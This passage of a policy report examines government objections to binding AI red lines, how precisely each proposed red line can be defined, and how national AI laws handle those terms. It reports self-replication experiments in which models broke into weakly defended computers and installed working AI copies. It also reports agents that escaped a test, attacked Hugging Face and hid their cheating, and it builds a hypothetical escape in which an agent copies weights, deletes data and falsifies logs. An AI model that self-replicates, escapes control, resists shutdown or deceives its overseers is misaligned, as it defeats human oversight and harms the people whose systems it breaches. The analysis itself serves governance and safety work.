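| Terms unclear | 3 | UK (Oct 2023, Feb 2025); Russia (Oct 2025) |
| Compliance uncheckable | 0 | – |
| Existing law or policy sufficient | 1 | US (Nov 2025) |
| Sovereignty or opposition to global governance | 4 | US (Sept 2025, Nov 2025, Feb 2026, Sept 2026) |
| Competitiveness or innovation | 3 | UK (Oct 2023); US (Nov 2025, Feb 2026) |
| Other: balance, procedure, forum or cost | 8 | Russia (Oct 2025); France, UK and US jointly (Oct 2025); Japan (Nov 2025); US, UK, EU, Canada with Australia and New Zealand, and Zambia (all Nov 2026) |

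Sorting these reasons takes some judgement. Sunak said that AI was poorly understood, which is broader than saying that a legal term is unclear, and Britain's complaint in Paris was about the substance of a declaration. Under a stricter reading, only Russia said that a missing definition was an obstacle. The numbers also don't represent shares of world opinion, because the United States alone made five of the statements and joined a sixth, and most governments that abstained on nuclear command are absent from the table.

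The zero for verification is the most striking result, and it has several possible explanations. The first is that these texts contained almost nothing to inspect. A government has little reason to complain about weak checks on a three-day meeting. Even the demand for human control in nuclear command included no obligation to prove compliance, and a nuclear power worried about its rivals could ignore that demand more easily than it could ignore a treaty.

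Another possible explanation is that a government that rejects international control altogether never gets as far as discussing the details. If American officials had accepted a treaty in principle, they might well have asked next how anyone would check China's compliance. Governments may also keep worries about verification private, since admitting that they could not detect a rival's cheating would reveal something about their intelligence services. Officials also choose reasons to suit their audience. "Sovereignty" appeals to voters at home, and a call for "balance" lets an ally vote no without seeming hostile to the sponsor.

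None of these statements gave verification as a reason for declining binding limits. This counts against one version of the sceptical story, in which governments used verification as a public excuse. The difficulty of checking compliance may still have held governments back in private, or might have become an obstacle later in negotiations.

### Offers to fix the technical problems

Sunak did the most to address the problem he had named. In the speech in which he declined to legislate, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and work out what each could do. Britain had already put £100 million into an AI safety taskforce, a sum he described as more than any other country had spent. He also proposed an international panel of experts, inspired by the one on climate change, to publish a report on the state of AI science. By the effort test this counts in his favour, although the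 spending also served other purposes, since Sunak wanted Britain to attract AI companies and presented safe AI as good for growth.

In their statements, American officials named no technical problem to fix. Kratsios did announce an AI Agent Standards Initiative in New Delhi to help industry develop open and secure standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Such standards could eventually supply useful definitions, but he presented them as a way to win public confidence and speed up adoption. The administration was not against verification as such, since Trump had proposed using AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons.

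In its October 2025 statement, Russia said definitions were missing but did not offer to help draft them. In the same speech, it opposed a proposal by Brazil and Norway for a UN group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. Its delegate argued that experts could not usefully design checks before states knew what a future treaty would require. He said Russia would stay out of the group and would renegotiate from scratch any verification system built on the group's work.

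The group was to study warheads, but the argument would apply equally to AI. Taken together, Russia's positions require definitions first, then commitments, then methods of checking. Each step is defensible, but a government that follows this order can block verification research until the definitions are settled, and it can keep them unsettled by declining to discuss them.

The United States also voted against the expert group, saying it shared the goal of better verification but objected to the cost. France and Egypt voted in favour, though Egypt warned that nuclear powers might use discussions of verification as "an additional pretext to delay implementation" of promises they had already made.

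## How precisely each proposed red line can be defined

Russia complained in 2025 that countries share no understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control". That objection is fair for some of the proposed red lines but almost irrelevant to others. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) sets a reasonable standard, under which the prohibited behaviour should be definable, measurable and unacceptable to nearly everyone, and the rule should be the same everywhere. Its contributors concede that three of their nine examples do not meet this standard.

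Most of the campaign's examples are about a sentence long, and nobody can judge how precise they are until someone writes them out as rules. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* contains some wording that such rules could draw on. It records what 76 experts from 16 countries discussed in London in December 2025, though not all of them endorsed the wordings it lists.

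### Nuclear launch, impersonation and surveillance

The Global Call for AI Red Lines would stop governments from delegating "nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI. The part about launch authority is easy to turn into a rule: no automated system may order or carry out a nuclear launch unless an authorised person has decided to launch. This rule does not need to define AI, because it covers a neural network and a simple timer alike. It does depend on what counts as a person's decision. An examiner could test this by going through the launch procedure and checking whether a missile would launch if every person in the chain did nothing.

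The borderline case is an officer who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation and no other source of information. The London experts called this "rubber-stamping" and expected it to be hard to detect. This is a real gap, but a government can promise never to remove the officer even if it hasn't settled how much time the officer needs to think. The phrase "critical command-and-control decisions" is much less precise. It might include early-warning software that only tells the officer that missiles are coming, so a careful drafter would put it in a separate article or leave it out.

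A rule against impersonation could require operators to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and forbid the system to deny it when someone sincerely asks. The campaign's version depends on whether a system "deceives" users, which is likely to cause arguments about what a user believed. "Disclose" is a better term because an inspector can check for disclosure by posing as an ordinary customer, looking for the notice and asking whether they are talking to AI. Role-play is an easy case, since someone who asks a chatbot to play a human character knows what it is. A salesman who sends AI-written emails under his own name without reading them is a harder case, but negotiators could settle it in one sentence either way.

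"Mass surveillance" is hard to define because of the word "mass". A rule might forbid governments to use AI to identify or track people in public unless they have specific grounds to suspect each person. The test would compare the people the system tracked with those the authorities had grounds to track. But if the police ran face recognition in every railway station for an hour to find one abducted child, the software might scan a million faces. Governments would have to agree whether to count everyone scanned or only the child, and how long the police could keep the data on everyone else. The 193 UNESCO members that called for a ban on mass surveillance did not need to agree on either point.

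The London experts also discussed a ban on monitoring people because of their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression. This drops the word "mass" and depends instead on the purpose of the monitoring, but a government can describe a protest movement as a security threat. Another proposal from the meeting would reject justifications based on intent for collecting data on whole populations, which suggests that some participants saw this weakness.

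### Weapons, cyberattacks and the off switch

Treaties already prohibit biological and chemical weapons, so the difficulty in the weapons red line is defining "facilitate". The World Economic Forum contributors point out that what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. One London wording would forbid any response containing information that can assist malicious actors, including molecular structures and protein sequences that someone could use to make a weapon. Read literally, this wording would forbid sharing a good deal of ordinary biochemistry.

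A more measurable rule would forbid developers to release a model that raises a novice's chance of completing a key step towards such a weapon by more than an agreed amount. Researchers can measure this with an "uplift study", which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such studies and found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus from scratch, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

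A measure exists here but an agreed number does not, so governments would still have to decide whether a fivefold increase is too much. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 15 to 75 percent are both fivefold, but they call for different responses. The same protocol may also help a laboratory that is developing a vaccine, which makes that laboratory's AI assistant the borderline case.

For cyberattacks, the campaign would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. Its 2026 examples include agents that carry out a whole attack on well-defended infrastructure by themselves, and agents that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Under the second example, a model could cross the line without changing, simply because defenders became slower. The IDAIS scientists instead drew the line at attacks that cause "serious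 financial losses or equivalent harm", according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024). Courts can apply that criterion after an attack, but it gives a developer little guidance before a release.

A workable clause would probably name a standard set of defended test systems and prohibit the open release of any agent that breaks into more than an agreed share of them unaided. The borderline case is a tool that a security company publishes to help its customers find their own weaknesses. It has the same abilities as an attacker's tool, so whether it is prohibited depends on what counts as "uncontrolled".

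The campaign's shutdown rule differs from the rule it came from. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* traces it to the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, which urged a "Termination Obligation", a duty to switch off systems no longer under human control. The campaign would prohibit people from developing a system that they "cannot" immediately terminate, so the rule now concerns a property of the system.

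A shutdown drill could test a rule that developers must be able to shut down their models. An inspector would give the order and measure how long every copy takes to stop, and the treaty would set the time limit. This works for a model that runs only in its developer's data centres. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), thousands of strangers may run copies that the developer cannot stop. On a strict reading, the rule would therefore prohibit every downloadable model, however harmless. If negotiators don't intend that, they need a second threshold for how capable a model must be before the rule applies.

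### Self-replication

Researchers disagreed about whether AI had already crossed the red line on self-replication, in large part because they tested different things under the same name. They disagreed even though self-replication looks like the easiest behaviour to define, since copying is an identifiable act.

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI models had crossed the self-replication red line. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) counts a replication as successful when a running AI creates a separate copy that has the same functions and stays running. The researchers used two freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), and connected each to a program that let it type commands on a computer. The model's files were already in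 the working folder, and the machine had eight powerful chips, enough to run two copies at once. The researchers told each system to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and then did not intervene.

Qwen copied itself in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. Neither model refused. Some runs took more than 30 steps, and in one failed run the system shut down its own model while trying to resolve an apparent conflict between programs. In a variation, the researchers also got a copy to make another copy.

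This ability is real but close to ordinary system administration. The models did not have to find another computer, pay for it or break into it, and nobody was trying to stop them. The Fudan team's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), acknowledges that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had evaluated their own models on sets of smaller tasks and concluded that the models could complete only a few of the important ones.

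AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests replication as four separate abilities: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new computing hardware, and persisting there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models did well at obtaining computing power but less consistently in other areas.

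The benchmark never required a model to complete the tasks in sequence, so Claude's stronger results in 15 of the 20 families do not show that it is close to having the whole ability. A model with an even chance of passing each of four independent stages would get through all four only about 6 percent of the time. The five families in which Claude did worse could also stop it completely if they contained a step it could not avoid.

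In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the Fudan team's work as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. Because the two conflict, they call the overall case "speculative". The findings conflict less once the definitions of replication are separated, because a model can install a copy on a computer it already controls and still be unable to obtain a new computer or keep a copy running on it.

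By May 2026 measured ability had moved a long way. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, required the AI to break into a second computer, install a working model there and start it. They instructed the AI to do this, and the targets were deliberately easy, each with a single known type of weakness and no further defences. These were the success rates, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

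| Model that did the work | Release or size | Successful runs | Model it installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | Qwen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) | Qwen |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | Qwen |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 billion parameters | 9 of 47 (19%) | Itself |
| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion parameters | 16 of 48 (33%) | Itself |

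The last column matters for a treaty because a rule against an AI copying "itself" would not cover an AI that installs a different model. Claude and GPT run only on their companies' servers, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead of their own. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most successful at installing a working AI on someone else's machine, yet it would not have broken such a rule. The smaller Qwen model did copy itself, and in a separate run it spread through three further machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes after one initial instruction.

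A month later, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) still described current agents as not yet capable of fully autonomous replication using publicly available techniques. It relied on AISI work from 2025, which the Palisade results had partly superseded. But "fully autonomous" can also mean obtaining resources and evading defenders in the real world for a long time, which the Palisade experiment did not test.

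Whether AI has crossed the line therefore depends on which line a treaty draws:

| What counts as self-replication | Where the evidence stood in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Starting a copy, on request, on a computer the AI already controls | Crossed in 2024 |
| Breaking into a weakly defended computer, on request, and starting a copy there | Crossed in laboratory tests by May 2026 |
| Spreading and surviving against active defenders, over a long period | Not shown |
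| Trying to copy itself when nobody asked | Seen in some tests that put models under pressure |

The bottom row concerns what a system tends to do, while the others concern what it can do. Negotiators would also have to agree on what "authorisation" means. The Fudan researchers told their models to replicate, so on one reading a human had authorised every copy and there was no breach. The IDAIS version refers to human "approval and assistance". The Fudan models had approval but no assistance, and it is unclear whether that would be a breach.

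A clause could avoid most of this by forbidding developers to release a model that, in a standard test, gains access to a computer nobody gave it and starts a working AI there. The clause would depend on the meaning of "gains access", and it would cover Opus 4.6 as well as Qwen. It would permit a coding agent to launch ten copies of itself on its owner's servers to divide up a task. If one of those copies used a forgotten password to borrow a neighbouring department's server, the case would be borderline. Governments would still have to choose how well defended the test computer should be and what success rate is too high.

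### Self-improvement and automated research

The campaign would prohibit systems that can "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The London experts discussed a narrower ban on systems that update their own weights in real time. An engineer can check whether a system does this, but the ban would not cover the more likely route to self-improvement, in which AI does the research for a successor model. Participants said this had already begun and that any threshold would be arbitrary because the process is continuous.

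AI companies have nevertheless written thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as the campaign organiser Charbel-Raphaël Segerie quotes it, rates this capability "Critical" under either of two conditions. The first is a "superhuman research scientist agent". The second is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation normally takes about 20 weeks. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for the Critical level.

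Anthropic's comparable threshold used "effective training compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic estimated that this grew about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Its model would cross the threshold if two years of growth at that rate happened, or seemed likely to happen, in one year. That is 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold.

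If both measures of progress rise together, OpenAI's threshold corresponds to research at five times the usual speed and Anthropic's to twice the usual speed. A laboratory working at three times the usual speed would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but still be well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI's wording also requires that the model caused the speed-up, while Anthropic's indicator is total growth, which might also come from a very large purchase of chips. Because OpenAI requires the speed-up to last several months, the company would learn that it had crossed the line some time after doing so.

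Neither company's measure fits the campaign's wording very well, because the campaign's rule depends on whether improvements are authorised, not how fast they happen. A manager who approves a year of automated research on 1 January has arguably authorised every improvement that follows, however fast they come. This is a borderline case, but it is also roughly how a company would approve such research. A treaty rule would have to specify who authorises what, and how often, or else set a speed limit and an agreed way to measure progress.

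Both thresholds are given here as campaigners quoted them in late 2025, but a company can rewrite its policy without outside approval, and Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in 2026. Self-replication shows how much such revisions can change. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic first listed it as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in version 3.0. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Models' measured ability to self-replicate rose over the same period.

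### Superintelligence and MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, has made the most detailed attempt to define it for a treaty. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, defines artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The idea is clear enough, but the definition depends on what an AI could do, and nobody can run the decisive test of that.

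The drafters seem to know this, because the definition does little work in the rest of their text. They add a presumption that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is trying to build superintelligence. The limits themselves are numbers, mostly in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training:

| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
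|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports it in advance, and a new international agency may refuse or pause it |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions the agency approves |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited, with the same exceptions |
| Owning linked chips with more power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

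An inspector with access to the records could apply these rules without deciding what intelligence is. The draft also defines AI, broadly enough to cover any computer system that performs tasks requiring planning or learning. Russia's objection about the missing definition is much weaker here because nearly every case depends on the numbers.

Numerical limits also leave gaps. Sixteen H100 chips perform at most 15,840 trillion operations a second. At that rate, they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes them poorly suited to a large secret training run, but only about 73 days to reach the 10²³ limit for further training. Real training is slower than the theoretical maximum, but someone could still break the further-training limit within a year on equipment too small for the agency to monitor. The drafters call their figures guesses and let the agency revise them.

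The compute limit is also only a proxy for danger. A harmless medical model might need more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft allows exceptions if two thirds of the agency's executive council approve. A very efficient model might become dangerous below that limit, so the draft also restricts research, including any improvement to the methods of creating frontier models that makes them more capable or cheaper to develop. Those methods include the selection of training data, so a better filter for low-quality text would be restricted research, but better prompts would not, because they leave the model's parameters unchanged.

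Unlike the campaign's and the companies' approaches to self-improvement, MIRI's rule applies whether a person or an AI makes the improvement, and whether or not anybody authorised it. It is more precise because it prohibits more. A government that wants to ban only runaway self-improvement would also have to give up most ordinary progress in AI if it adopted this rule.

Segerie has suggested two ways to word a red line without a technical definition. One would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The other would prohibit releasing any system with a "non-trivial probability of killing everyone", as judged by an expert panel chosen by an international institution. Both rely on a procedure instead of a technical measure, and the dispute would then be about who sits on the panel.

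### Where the nine proposals stand

| Red line | Word it turns on | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Definable now** | | |
| AI control of nuclear launch | "Decided" | Only a minimum standard for the human decision |
| Undisclosed impersonation | "Disclose" | Rules for a few mixed cases |
| **Needs an agreed threshold** | | |
| Mass surveillance | "Mass" | How many people, for how long, on what grounds |
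| Help with weapons of mass destruction | "Facilitate" | How much uplift is too much |
| Uncontrolled cyber agents | "Uncontrolled" | Standard targets and a maximum success rate |
| Self-replication | "Gains access" | How hard the test is and a maximum success rate |
| Systems that cannot be shut down | "Cannot" | A time limit and a rule for published weights |
| **No accepted measure** | | |
| Self-improvement without authorisation | "Authorisation" | A shared measure of research speed, or of consent |
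| Superintelligence | "Could" | Any direct test; computing power is a stand-in |

These judgements are only about wording, not about whether anyone could check compliance. A few red lines could reasonably go in a different group. For example, someone who thinks rubber-stamping makes the nuclear rule worthless would put it in the middle group.

### The dispute between Habryka and Segerie

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, criticised the campaign on this point after its launch. He argued that a red line is a clear threshold that triggers drastic action when crossed, and that almost none of the campaign's examples meet that definition. He said that models improve steadily on replication benchmarks, with no natural stopping point, and that they had arguably crossed the weapons line already. He invented three red lines of his own, on job losses, misinformation and water use,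 and said he could not tell what distinguished them from the campaign's. He also feared that the signatories believed they were supporting very different things.

Segerie, who heads CeSIA and is one of the campaign's two lead organisers, replied that the exact wording is "pretty finicky and must emerge from a dedicated negotiation process". He accepted that the behaviour red lines have a troublesome grey area, but argued that a threshold doesn't have to mark a natural boundary. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set a maximum probability of catastrophe, and he thinks having a limit matters more than whether it is ten times higher or lower. He would leave the details out of the treaty and let a technical body update them.

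Habryka is right about most of the list as the campaign wrote it, though "almost none" understates how precise the rules on nuclear launch and impersonation are. Segerie's answer is good for the five proposals in the middle of the table, because each involves something measurable and negotiators can choose a limit. It is much weaker for self-improvement and superintelligence. Aviation regulators can debate an acceptable crash rate because everyone agrees on what a crash is, but nobody has a similarly agreed definition for these two.

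Segerie also explained why the call named no specific red line. He wrote that including one "would have been likely suicidal for the whole project", and that even the core team was too unsure about the wordings, some of which he thought would do more harm than good. The risk to the project was about keeping a coalition together, and it would have applied even to a perfectly precise definition if some signatories disliked it. The team's uncertainty about wording does support the claim that definitions are hard.

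## What national AI laws show about defining the terms

Legislatures have already defined some of the terms in the proposed red lines. Between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states adopted nearly the same legal definition of an AI catastrophe. The European Union has banned a list of AI practices since February 2025. These laws weaken the claim that nobody could define the terms, if wording that works in a statute would also work in a treaty.

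### Three states with the same definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, all regulate companies that build the largest models. Their main definitions use the same figures:

- A **frontier model** is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning.
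- A **large frontier developer** is a company that trains such a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.
- A **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.
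- A **critical safety incident** is any of four events: a catastrophic risk comes true; somebody is hurt because of unauthorised access to a model's weights; somebody is hurt because the developer lost control of the model; or the model deceives its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

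The three kinds of catastrophe closely match the campaign's red lines on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. One of the weapons wordings discussed in London would have covered a good deal of ordinary biochemistry. The states avoid this problem by excluding information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a model that repeats a textbook does not legally count as creating a catastrophic risk.

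Nobody had to prove that 50 victims was the correct threshold. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, set its threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people and kept the $1 billion figure.

New York's law also faced a dispute over unclear terms. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That version covered only models whose computing power had also cost more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* records. Legislators replaced much of the text with California's, and Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. Her conduct is consistent with a sincere objection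 to the wording, although the amendments changed more than the definitions.

However, the three laws define what counts as a disaster but let the companies decide which capabilities are dangerous. Each large developer must publish a safety framework with its own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The campaign wants governments to decide how much help with a weapon, or how much hacking ability, is too much, but these legislatures did not.

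### Europe, South Korea and China

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its compute threshold ten times lower. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer can try to rebut this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as systemic risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk is vaguer than California's definition of catastrophic risk. It includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of victims.

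Article 5 of the Act is much closer to a list of red lines. As adopted, it prohibits eight practices:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, with similar effects;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
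- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions.

The fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

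The rule on biometric identification avoids the word "mass", the term that makes a surveillance red line so hard to define, and instead depends on where, when and why the police use the technology. Police who scan every face in a railway station to find one abducted child could fall under an exception for searching for specific victims, but only if a national law allows it and, except in urgent cases, a court or an independent authority approves it beforehand. They would also have to limit the search in time and place. European governments therefore settled most of this borderline case without agreeing how many people must be scanned for surveillance to count as "mass".

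The Commission published its guidelines on the prohibitions on 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect. Under the guidelines, for example, the ban on emotion recognition covers software that infers an employee's emotions from typing rhythm, because that is biometric data, but not software that infers them from the content of a written text. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 5 means.

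South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its enforcement decree applies risk-management duties to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP that also meet other criteria. The Act defines "high-impact" AI separately, by listing sectors in which a system could seriously affect people's lives or rights, such as health care, energy, hiring and lending.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require online services to put noticeable labels on synthetic text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in the files. The EU requires AI systems that interact with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The two rules don't share a definition, because the Chinese one mainly covers content and the European one also covers conversations. But both are based on disclosure, which also makes the red line on impersonation fairly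 easy to write.

### One incident under several laws

An example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose an American company offers a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in Europe and all three states. In March 2027, an agent running on the model leaves a security test, copies the model's weights to a cloud company's servers without permission and deletes customers' data there. The incident causes $40 million in damage, and nobody is hurt.

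Most people would call this a serious loss of control, but the company might not have to report it to any of the three states. The damage is only 4 percent of the $1 billion threshold, and copying the weights or losing control of the model counts only if somebody is hurt.

The company might still have to report the incident as deception if the agent falsified its logs to hide the escape. The company could reply that the test was "designed to elicit this behavior", and a regulator could answer that the test was meant to elicit hacking, not lying. Such a dispute is plausible. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination when they broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

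The answer differs even within California's law. Its section on whistleblowers has a separate definition of a critical safety incident, which includes unauthorised copying of weights if it damages property. The invented escape is therefore a critical safety incident under the rules that protect employees, but not under the rules on reporting to the state.

In the EU, a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property, so the company would probably have to report the escape to the Commission's AI Office. Small changes to the story give different results:

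| What happens | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million in damage, nobody hurt | No report | Probably a report |
| The same, but the agent also falsified its logs | A report if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably a report |
| The loss of control also injures one technician | Report | Report |
| One technician is injured, but the model used only 5 × 10²⁵ operations | No report | Report |

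When the states require a report, California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A developer with $300 million in revenue would have the same duty to report, but California and New York penalize only large developers for failing to do so.

South Korea's compute threshold would also cover the model, and its law requires the developer to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. China's labelling rule would not apply to the escape. None of these AI laws prohibits building a model that can escape, whereas a behaviour red line would.

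### A bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go that far. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Its definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed between those dates. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Models already on sale by 2026 arguably met that definition.

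Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion is close to the definition in MIRI's draft treaty and is just as hard to test.

Like MIRI, the sponsors added rules that are easier to apply. The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department sets rules. It would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Stan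 says the sponsors' summary also treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

In November, Del Schlangen argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the precursor clause would outlaw existing products. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits, and when the sponsors announced the bill, they warned that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Schlangen also pointed out that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it, and that its criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison for individuals, cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

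The objection is convincing as a criticism of the text, but it combines two faults. "Greatly accelerate" is vague, because a court would need to know how much faster research has to become. "Automate" is clearer but covers too much. Better drafting could fix the vagueness, but the breadth is partly a disagreement about policy, since people who want to stop AI from automating AI research may intend to cover today's models.

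The sponsors seem to have expected to find these abilities in existing systems, because their summary describes an agency that would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", including the ability to subvert shutdown commands. This would partly answer Schlangen if companies could remove such abilities before anyone faced prosecution. Casar has also proposed a "skinny bill" against self-improvement alone, which he thought might win some Republican support. But when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the broader bill, so the narrower proposal did not yet have its own definition.

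The compute figures in these laws and in the bill are similar, but their consequences are not:

| Rule | Training compute | What applies above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ or more | Development stops until a new department sets rules |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The developer must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10²⁶ | The developer must publish information and report critical incidents |
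| South Korea | At least 10²⁶, with other criteria | The developer must manage risks and submit the results to the government |

The EU and the bill use nearly the same number, the EU to require risk management and the bill to stop development. Such numbers go out of date as training methods improve, but legislators on both sides of the Atlantic could still specify one in 2026.

Some opposition to the bill had little to do with wording. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, objected to a permanent ban by one country alone in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. Perfect definitions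 would probably not have improved those odds.

### Would the same definitions work in a treaty?

Legislators can tolerate more vagueness in a disclosure law than in a ban. The California Legislature did not define "cyberattack", "serious injury" or "evading the control" in its disclosure law. A company unsure whether an event counts can report it at little expense. Under a ban, the same doubt might force a company to abandon a model that cost billions of dollars to build, and under a treaty, a government might have to order every company in the country to do so.

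National laws also come with institutions that can settle unclear cases. New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. California's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and covered developers. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law applies to it and whether outsiders can verify this. If doubts remain, a court can decide. Most treaties have nothing comparable, and a government accused of a violation can often refuse to let an international court hear the case.

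The biggest difference between these laws and a treaty is who has to obey them. California, New York and Illinois all exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These legislatures were defining limits for companies, and they left out the activities that governments are most reluctant to restrict. A treaty on nuclear command or autonomous weapons would deal almost entirely with those activities. Even a treaty about private developers would have to cover government laboratories, because otherwise a state could move the prohibited work into one.

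Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the best evidence that vague terms alone do not make a shared prohibition impossible. It bans practices outright, some of its bans restrict governments' own police, and most of it applies in all 27 EU countries, despite their different legal traditions. Those countries accepted terms such as "manipulative" and "significant harm" before the Commission had published its guidelines.

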